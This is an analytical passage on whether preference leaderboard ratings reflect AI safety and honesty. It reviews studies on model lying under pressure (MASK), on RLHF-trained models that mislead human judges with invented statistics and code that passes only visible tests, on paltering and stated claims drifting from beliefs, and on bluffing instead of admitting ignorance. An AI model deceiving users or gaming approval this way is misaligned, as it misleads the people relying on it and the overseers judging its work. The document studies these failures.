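If the correlation ρ across all models is 0.60 and the top models' ratings have a quarter of the full spread, the expected correlation among the top models is only 0.18. This assumes that the same linear relationship holds across the whole leaderboard, which may not be true. Voting noise also affects the order more when ratings are close together, which would weaken the correlation further.

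Correlations are stronger when the models being compared vary widely. The models in *Safetywashing* ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Its correlations cover that whole range, so a buyer comparing three leading models should expect much weaker ones.

Safety scores can also bunch at the maximum. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between them. After they averaged three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the partial correlation with AgentHarm rose from +0.50 to +0.72.

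### Small samples

Most of these studies include fewer than 30 models, and chance alone can produce large correlations in samples of that size. The table gives the approximate size that a Spearman correlation must reach, in either direction, before chance would produce it less than 5% of the time:

| Number of models | Smallest correlation unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
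| 18 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

*RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten models trained from the same base model, which removes several confounders. Because ten models is a small sample, it treats any correlation weaker than 0.65 as possibly due to chance.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between performance on AgentHarm and recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. In their first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which misleadingly looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and treating harmless behaviour fairly. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

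Small samples also miss real relationships. A study of 18 models would detect a true correlation of 0.4 only about 35% of the time, so finding no significant correlation does not rule out a fairly strong one.

The thresholds in the table also assume that the models are independent, but models from the same company are not. Five versions of one company's model provide less information than five models from different companies. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer at a time from their 18 models, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, compared with +0.02 for the full set. Testing many dispositions also makes false positives more likely, since about one in 20 unrelated pairs will pass the 5% threshold by chance.

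### A general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character*, by Nora Petrova and John Burden, offers some evidence that safety is nearly a single trait. The study used many scenarios in which a simulated user keeps pushing the model. In one, the user asks for help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, then claims start-up experience when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest behaviour.

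The researchers then applied the technique from *Safetywashing* to 37 behaviours instead of capability tests. The first principal component, which they call a general alignment factor, explained 60.2% of the variation between models, and the next explained only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive. Strategic deception and sycophancy scores correlated strongly with the general factor (0.96 and 0.89). Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) correlated only weakly with it (0.23), and self-preservation had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11).

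The general alignment factor partly tracks capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. The study did not compare the factor with Arena ratings. If the 2024 correlation of 0.62 between Arena ratings and capability still held, capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.62 × 0.72 = +0.45 between Arena ratings and the factor. This estimate is also only illustrative, because it combines figures from very different sets of models.

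These figures also imply that the more capable models in this study tended to be less sycophantic, whereas in *Safetywashing* they tended to be more so. The sycophancy score has a correlation of 0.89 with the general factor, which has a correlation of 0.72 with capability. If the 19 models are typical of the 24, the score's correlation with capability must therefore be at least 0.3. The tests differ, and the newer study includes closed models, so this reversal does not prove a change over time, but it is what one would expect if leading developers had worked on sycophancy in the meantime.

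The study has fewer models than behaviours, which makes the general factor less stable. One judge graded everything, so a preference for some models' manner would raise all their scores together. Judges from OpenAI and Google mostly agreed with it on which answers were better, but they could share its preferences. The researchers also note that the factor might exist only because developers train for many good behaviours at once, in which case improving one behaviour would not necessarily improve the others. They add that MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, found no correlation between honesty and general capability.

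A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to describe the results. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. One of the three factors, strictness about refusing, was almost unrelated to the factor that included TruthfulQA. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same concept ranked models consistently for capabilities but not for safety. The researchers don't conclude that the safety tests are bad, since a concept such as harmlessness may have several parts.

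The two results are compatible because the studies tested different behaviours in different ways. *Pressure Reveals Character* mostly rewards good judgement under pressure, while several of the eight benchmarks in the larger study depend on how readily a model refuses. Stricter models did better on HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful. If voters dislike refusals, Arena ratings could correlate negatively with HarmBench scores and positively with OR-Bench-Hard scores, and both would be reported as correlations with safety.

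## Preference votes and safety ratings on the same answers

Correlations across models depend heavily on which models and tests a researcher chooses. A more direct approach is to ask the same people which of two answers they prefer and how safe each one is. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare two models' answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between 13 models.

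The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The two most important are harmlessness (the answer avoids dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (it is correct and follows current guidelines). A score of −1 means the answer could mislead or omits something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. The researchers count both as failures.

In the paper's data, clinicians usually prefer the safer answer when they see a difference, but a ranking built from their votes can still be a bad guide to which model is safest. The paper's conclusion that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety is broader than its data support.

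Harmlessness in this study mostly meant medical competence, because the clinicians asked ordinary medical questions and a harmful answer was usually a mistake. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models lie or help with dangerous requests, but good evidence about how much a voter's view of safety affects their vote.

### Preference rank and failure rates

The paper gives results for 12 of the 13 models. The last column marks the models that the clinicians also tested on images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

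| Preference rank | Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| 6 | Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
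| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

GPT-OSS 120B, the model clinicians preferred most, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0%. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third in preference and had the lowest rate, at 5.0%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second from last but had the second-lowest failure rate.

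The paper emphasises the gap between the leader's 18.0% failure rate and the 7.2% of "a more conservative model", which is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second-placed model. The confidence intervals for their preference scores overlap, so the votes barely distinguish two models whose failure rates differ by 10.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that a ranking can miss large differences in safety, but it is not evidence that clinicians prefer less safe models, since two of their top three are among the three with the fewest harmlessness failures.

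The paper also states that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. But in the table, every model's average harmlessness score is positive, and only Qwen-VL Max, which came ninth, has a negative average for accuracy.

### The reported correlation

Elhassan and colleagues plot preference rank against harmlessness failures and report a Spearman correlation of −0.64. Rank 1 is the most preferred model, so a negative correlation should mean that more popular models fail more often.

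The table gives a different result. Ranking the 12 models from the lowest failure rate to the highest, with Pixtral Large and GPT-4o tied, and comparing this order with the preference ranking gives Σd² = 267.5:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 267.5) / (12 × 143) ≈ +0.06

That is almost no relationship. The same calculation for accuracy failures gives +0.08.

A different sign convention can't explain the discrepancy. If the researchers used preference scores, where higher is better, −0.64 would mean that popular models fail less often, which contradicts the paper's argument. The correlation calculated from the table would then be −0.06, still far from −0.64. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the discrepancy either, because the correlation would stay between about −0.16 and +0.27 wherever that model came in the two rankings. The appendix neither defines the sign nor lists the values behind the plot,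 so the two correlations cannot be reconciled.

Another table in the paper adds to the doubt because it gives harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% for shorter cases and 36.9% for longer ones, both higher than the overall rate of any listed model. The two tables probably use different data.

With only 12 models, a correlation would have to reach about ±0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Removing GPT-OSS 120B would raise the correlation to +0.38, with more popular models tending to fail less.

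The models also answered different questions. Clinicians found a harmlessness or accuracy failure in 89.9% of answers about ECGs, but in only 0.5% of those about endocrinology (hormone disorders). The five models tested on ECG images have the five highest accuracy failure rates in the table, at least partly because they had harder cases. Among the other seven, the correlation between preference rank and harmlessness failures is −0.21, which is far too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The researchers warn against treating the table as a direct comparison of the models.

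### Vote by vote

Individual votes avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. The researchers had scores and the other information they needed on both answers for 5,168 comparisons. They report how often the answer the clinician chose scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored the same or lower. The other figures below are calculated from those two.

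| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they chose the less harmful one 93% of the time. They chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy scores differed.

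The paper stresses that in 46.0% of votes the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other. In most of these votes the two answers tied on harmlessness, so neither seemed safer to the voter. In about 80% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored higher on at least one of the four criteria.

The true agreement may be weaker than these figures suggest. The same clinician cast the vote and scored the answers, and someone who already likes an answer may score it higher on everything. A better test would have one clinician vote and another score the answers. The 5,168 comparisons are also less than a fifth of the total, and agreement may differ in the rest.

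### Safety and presentation

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict votes from three groups of features: safety (accuracy and harmlessness), surface features (length, clarity and completeness) and behaviour (refusing, or referring the case to a more senior person or a more urgent service). They scored the predictions with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than a coin toss and 1 if they are certain and always right.

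The safety scores alone reached a pseudo-R² of 0.551, which means a prediction based only on them gives the winning answer a geometric average probability of about 73%. The surface features alone reached 0.588, which corresponds to an average probability of about 75%. Using all the predictors together raises pseudo-R² to 0.731 and the average probability to 83%.

The paper describes this as surface features outweighing safety, but the difference is small and the two groups overlap a lot. Their separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 they reach together. Adding surface features to safety raises pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding safety to surface features raises it by 0.14. The other 0.41 or so is shared. Correct answers are often clearer and more complete too, and we can't tell from these data which quality won the vote.

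In medicine, a clinician who votes for the more complete answer may also be voting for the safer one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on 100 real cases that doctors had sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variants. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

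Refusals and referrals explained almost none of the clinicians' votes, with a pseudo-R² of 0.0002. But refusals were rare in these data, so they could hardly have explained many votes even if clinicians strongly disliked them. On Arena, by contrast, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found that refusals on ethical grounds clearly lose votes.

Clinicians on another platform gave written explanations for 153 of their 1,571 preferences (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *MedArena*). About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician rejected an answer because it described a structure that wasn't in the image. These clinicians may have cared at least as much about accuracy as about detail, since people have little reason to mention accuracy when both answers are right.

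### How a safer model can rank lower

Suppose two models, X and Y, answer the same 100 questions. On 90 of them, their answers are equally safe, but X writes more clearly and wins 60. On the other 10, one answer is safer, and the clinicians always choose it. Y wins 8 of these and X wins 2.

X wins 62 votes to Y's 38, which would put it about 85 points ahead on Arena's scale. Y is the safer model, and no vote went to a less safe answer. X still ranks higher because the answers differed in clarity much more often than in safety. If models become safer and fewer answers are visibly dangerous, it will be even harder to tell from votes which model is safest.

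Ratings are relative, so a model that often gets hard questions can also have a high failure rate and a good rating, as long as its opponents fail on those questions too. If both models misread an ECG, for example, one of them still wins the vote.

Votes also don't record how bad a failure was. A model loses one vote whether it recommends a fatal drug dose or writes a badly organised paragraph. If a model recommends a fatal dose once in every 200 answers and always loses the vote when it does, its win rate falls by at most half a percentage point. Between evenly matched models, that drop is about 3 points on Arena's scale, which is too little to notice.

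Average safety scores can hide failures in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B Meditron and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost identical average harmlessness scores, 0.93 and 0.92, but the Meditron model failed on harmlessness 14.8% of the time, about twice as often as Gemini. These failure rates combine answers that could mislead with answers that are dangerous, so we can't tell from them how often each model gave dangerous answers.

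### A safety-adjusted ranking

Elhassan and colleagues propose a correction that reverses a clinician's vote if the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. They report that refitting the Bradley–Terry model to the corrected votes changed the order of the models considerably, with several more cautious models moving up.

The correction is simple, but going by the contradiction rates above, it would reverse only between 4.0% and 6.1% of the comparisons with complete scores. That could change the order of closely matched models. For example, a model that beats a rival with 53% of the votes would fall behind if 4% of those votes were reversed against it. The correction would not change any votes between X and Y, because none of them contradicted the safety scores, so X would still rank first.

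The rule also ignores the size of the difference, so a one-point gap in harmlessness counts as much as a four-point gap. When one answer is more harmless and the other more accurate, the rule always reverses the clinician's vote, because the answer the clinician rejected scores higher on one criterion.

The researchers say their adjusted ranking is not a definitive safety leaderboard, partly because the models still answered different cases. They also recommend reporting failure rates directly for each specialty. Reporting these rates seems more useful than reversing votes, especially if every model answers the same questions. A buyer could then see how much clinicians like a model and how often it gives harmful advice.

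### Other answers with both labels

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) provides a more extreme example. It compared a model trained for several therapeutic goals with its base model. The trained model did better on both measures, winning nearly 100% of comparisons on overall preference but only about 54% on safety. The study used an LLM judge and checked its preferences against those of clinicians.

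For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset built for safety training, crowd workers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless. People may find it easier to spot an unsafe answer than to compare degrees of harm, which is another reason to report failure rates directly.

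In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers judging the same set of answers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% of the time about which answer was better overall. Overall agreement was probably lower because people weigh helpfulness and safety differently when the two conflict.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected both preference votes and safety ratings on a larger scale and labelled harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. Researchers could use these labels to check whether people reject severely harmful answers more reliably than mildly harmful ones, which MOOVE's combined failure rates don't show.

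Public votes may be worse evidence of safety than clinicians' votes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits people favoured in several preference datasets and found that Arena voters, unlike those in the other datasets, showed almost no preference for less harmful answers. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Arena users often chose toxic answers over refusals. Relabelling the harmful examples, an approach similar to the safety-adjusted ranking, improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance. The clinicians were judging sincere questions in their own field, where a harmful answer is also a bad one, whereas some Arena users are asking for the harmful answer.

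## Honesty and calibration

The clinicians in the previous study could judge whether an answer was accurate, but not whether the model was honest. Calibration, a third property, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A model that is often 95% sure of false claims, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, is badly calibrated even if it is honest.

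Leaderboard voters can catch an error by looking it up. They would have to track many answers to notice poor calibration, and they would have to know what the model believed to be sure it had lied. A rating could therefore reflect accuracy fairly well while hardly reflecting honesty. Tests such as TruthfulQA can't show whether ratings reflect honesty, because they mostly measure accuracy and their scores rise with capability.

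### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. **Pressure.** The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement or a grant proposal that would be stronger with a false figure.
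2. **Belief.** The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two related questions to check that the answers fit together. A model whose answers conflict counts as having no belief.
3. **Comparison.** An LLM judge works out which version of the fact the model asserted under pressure and which it gave in the neutral questions. If the two differ, the model lied. If they match, it was honest. Answers that avoid the point go into a separate category. The neutral answers, compared with the truth, also give an accuracy score.

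The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o answered, they also removed the pressure and asked whether it had just told the truth. Its replies matched the test's labels in 83.6% of cases.

A model's honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples in which it lied, so evasive answers and cases where it has no belief count in its favour. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard shows that these make up about 25% to 35% of responses on the private version of the test, depending on the model. They raise scores considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 on the original examples because it lied in 26.6% of them, but no model in the paper's main comparison gave the honest answer more than 46% of the time.

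MASK also misses some deception. It counts lies of omission as evasion, as the researchers acknowledge in the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something other than the proposition MASK checks. When a second LLM judge read whole transcripts, it often found lies in ones MASK had labelled honest. The paper still describes MASK as usable for comparing models, since differences between them should show up despite these errors.

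It is less clear how well the MASK score predicts behavior in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a social deduction game in which an impostor must deceive the other players. A model's MASK score did not significantly predict how often it won as the impostor. This is weak evidence because it covers only 12 models, and winning also takes skill, which an honest model may have too.

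### Scale, capability and honesty

Of the ten models whose lie rates Ren and colleagues list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation of +0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers conclude only that scale does not make models more honest, and suggest that high scores come from design decisions and fine-tuning.

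Later scores on the public MASK leaderboard suggest the opposite. The table shows their correlations with three capability tests: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) and LiveBench (a regularly updated mixed test). Positive numbers mean that more capable models lied less.

| Capability test | Correlation with MASK (95% interval) | Entries | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro | Entries |
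|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) | 28 | 0.32 (−0.05 to 0.65) | 25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 (0.23 to 0.70) | 26 | 0.58 (0.29 to 0.75) | 23 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 (0.15 to 0.71) | 24 | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.78) | 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for a model of its ability, and leaving it out strengthens all three correlations. The interval for Humanity's Last Exam includes zero either way.

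These results may be consistent with the original one. A newer model can do better on capability tests than an older one that took more computing power to train, so honesty could fall with computing power and still rise with test scores. The sets of models also differ. Developers may have started training against this kind of lying in the meantime, or more capable models may be better at recognising a test of honesty. The correlations can't distinguish between these two explanations.

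Scores on MASK still vary widely. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed 67 entries with scores from 42.4 to 96.3. Of these, 24 scored above 80 and 16 below 50. Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports less favourable results for the models it tested, with only four scoring above 80 and 30% below 50.

### MASK scores and Arena ratings

The public tables of Scale Labs and Arena allow a direct comparison between honesty scores and ranks on a preference leaderboard, rather than scores on a capability test. The 20 models below came out between early 2024 and mid-2025. The honesty scores are from October 2026 and the Arena ranks are from 22 November 2026.

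| Model | MASK honesty score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.9 | 128 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1 | 189 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0 | 268 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 72.3 | 204 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 | 207 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4 | 252 |
| o1 | 59.3 | 168 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 | 175 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9 | 96 |
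| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 53.0 | 138 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.9 | 274 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1 | 217 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 48.9 | 231 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 47.5 | 291 |
| o3-mini (high) | 46.8 | 215 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 44.5 | 177 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6 | 193 |

Ranking the models on both measures gives Σd² = 954, and a Spearman correlation of

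ρ = 1 − (6 × 954) / (20 × 399) ≈ +0.28

Higher-rated models were slightly more honest in this sample, but the 95% confidence interval (about −0.20 to 0.65) ranges from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. One match is inexact because Scale Labs tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025.

A model's developer predicts its honesty score much better than its Arena rating does. Anthropic's six models have the six highest honesty scores, although their Arena ranks range from 128th to 268th. The two models with the best Arena ranks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, both lied in more than 40% of examples. Among the 14 models from other developers, the correlation between Arena rating and honesty is +0.31, which is also too weak to rule out chance.

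The sample is also biased because, according to Scale Labs, the people who wrote the pressure prompts tested them on seven models from 2024, including versions of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Prompts designed to work on older models may work less often on newer ones, which also tend to have higher ratings. This alone could produce a small positive correlation.

The overall alignment score in *Pressure Reveals Character*, which covers honesty and five other categories, gives a stronger result. It has a correlation of about +0.53 with Arena ratings, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, for 22 of the paper's 24 models matched to the closest versions on Arena's November 2026 board. The earlier estimate was that capability alone would produce a correlation of about +0.45 between Arena ratings and general alignment, so the ratings may add little to what a capability test already measures.

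### Training on approval

Comparisons across models can't show whether competing for votes makes a model less honest. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering this by testing people's judgements of a model's answers before and after preference training.

In the first task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of this task. In the second task, a coding model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This reward imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

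The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know which version of the model had produced them. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
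|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was barely more likely to be correct. They accepted 70% of the wrong answers from the model trained on Arena votes, up from 47% before that training. Both rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't be due to one version having harder questions.

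The trained models became better at defending errors. Before training, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed every test the judges thought of, but failed the full set of tests.

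Two checks support the researchers' explanation. The judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they did not put in less effort. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the models gave more correct answers and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward for approval, not reinforcement learning in general.

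This is strong evidence that training on votes can increase people's errors without improving the answers. Wen and colleagues didn't measure what the models represented as true, so it is not direct evidence of lying. A model may give a convincing argument for a wrong answer that it represents as right. The researchers did try a method that almost perfectly detects deliberately sabotaged code from a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model. The model could have had no internal sign that its answer was wrong, or the method could have missed it. The models were also small by current standards, and both tasks had a time limit.

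### Beliefs and claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did measure beliefs. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the main experiment, a model helps a shopper who wants a particular feature choose among three products. The shopper can see only the prices. The researchers tell the model that the cheapest product has the feature, tell it that the product lacks the feature, or give it no information either way.

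Researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model told a shopper that a product had a particular feature.

| What the model knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of dishonesty, since the model had the correct information and stated the opposite. In the middle row, it stated something as fact without having the information to support it. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

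To find out whether training had damaged the model's knowledge or its willingness to report it, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the facts and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also have an index near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

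The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's beliefs changed little, but its claims matched them less closely. An accuracy test with neutral questions could therefore miss the change.

Training also made paltering more harmful. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression estimating how much each tactic hurt the shopper's eventual purchase, the coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89. MASK would miss most paltering because it tests for false statements.

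The shopping task exaggerates the problem compared with ordinary use. The researchers chose the cheapest product because good news about it would please the shopper most, so the honest answer was often disappointing. On their more varied test of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language they tracked rose by only about 8% to 10%. People also disagreed a lot about what counted as bullshit, although the LLM judge's ratings usually matched the majority's. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can produce dishonesty when users can't check the facts, but not that typical preference training does so on this scale.

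### Calibration and guessing

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less closely afterwards. The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, not just RLHF. The result is consistent with the shopping experiment, where training reduced the model's use of its knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

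Most accuracy tests hide overconfidence because they reward guessing. A wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know", so a model has nothing to lose. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of hard factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

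*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to few hallucinations, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to high accuracy. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives results for two slightly later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. By October 2026 Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports much higher scores for the top models. The table combines these results with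 Arena ranks. Some of its figures are approximate because they are calculated from published ones.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Arena rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 54% | 40% | 88% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 43% | 33% | 58% | 47 |
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 49% | 81% | 113 |
| Grok 4 | original | 39% | 39% | 64% | 160 |
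| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 9 |

Among the four older models, Arena rank does little to predict guessing. Gemini 3 Pro ranks highest and was the most likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The newer models show that a model can be accurate and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than any other model, but when it didn't get one right, it usually gave a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right but made less than a quarter as many errors. Gemini 4 Argon, second on Arena, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

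Arena's top two models are therefore also the two least likely to guess wrongly. Both come from Google, so they are hardly independent evidence that voters now reward restraint. Google's models improved on both measures between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's newer model has a better Arena rank than Claude Opus 4.5, but its hallucination rate is no lower. The two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable, but different questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement at Google.

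A model could keep its hallucination rate low by declining whenever it had the slightest doubt, so that rate is not a pure measure of calibration either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a more direct test, which compares models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam with their accuracy. The Center combines this test with MASK and four others in a risk index. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's text and vision capability rankings but came ninth on the risk index, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest. These rankings don't separate calibration from the other risks, but they are another case in which the model with the better Arena rank did worse on safety.

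### What voters can notice

Voters have a fair chance of catching a false statement about something they can test or, like the clinicians, know well. They can also notice when an answer contradicts itself, but the models in the passage experiment stopped contradicting themselves during training.

Users are much less likely to catch a model misleading them when only the model has the information. A shopper can't see the product's features, and someone who delegates a task to an agent may never find out whether it did the checks it reports. Paltering is hard to catch even when the user has the facts, because every sentence is true.

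In other cases, the voter wants the model to lie. In the private version of MASK, 12.4% of the examples test whether a model will produce disinformation, and another 20.6% have it continue a draft that contains falsehoods. The lies would deceive someone other than the person asking, who may well prefer the model that complies. Voters could then favour dishonest models even if they noticed every false statement.

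Detection rates determine whether bluffing wins votes. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. If it admits this, it wins 40% of its battles. If it bluffs, it wins 60% when the voter accepts the bluff and 10% when the voter doesn't. With *a* as the probability that the voter accepts it, the bluff wins

0.6*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

of the time, which is more than 40% if *a* is above 0.6. The win rates are invented, but Wen and colleagues provide realistic values for *a*. Before training on Arena votes, people accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers, so a bluff would win 33% of battles and admitting ignorance would be the better choice. After training they accepted 70.2%, and the bluff would win 45%.

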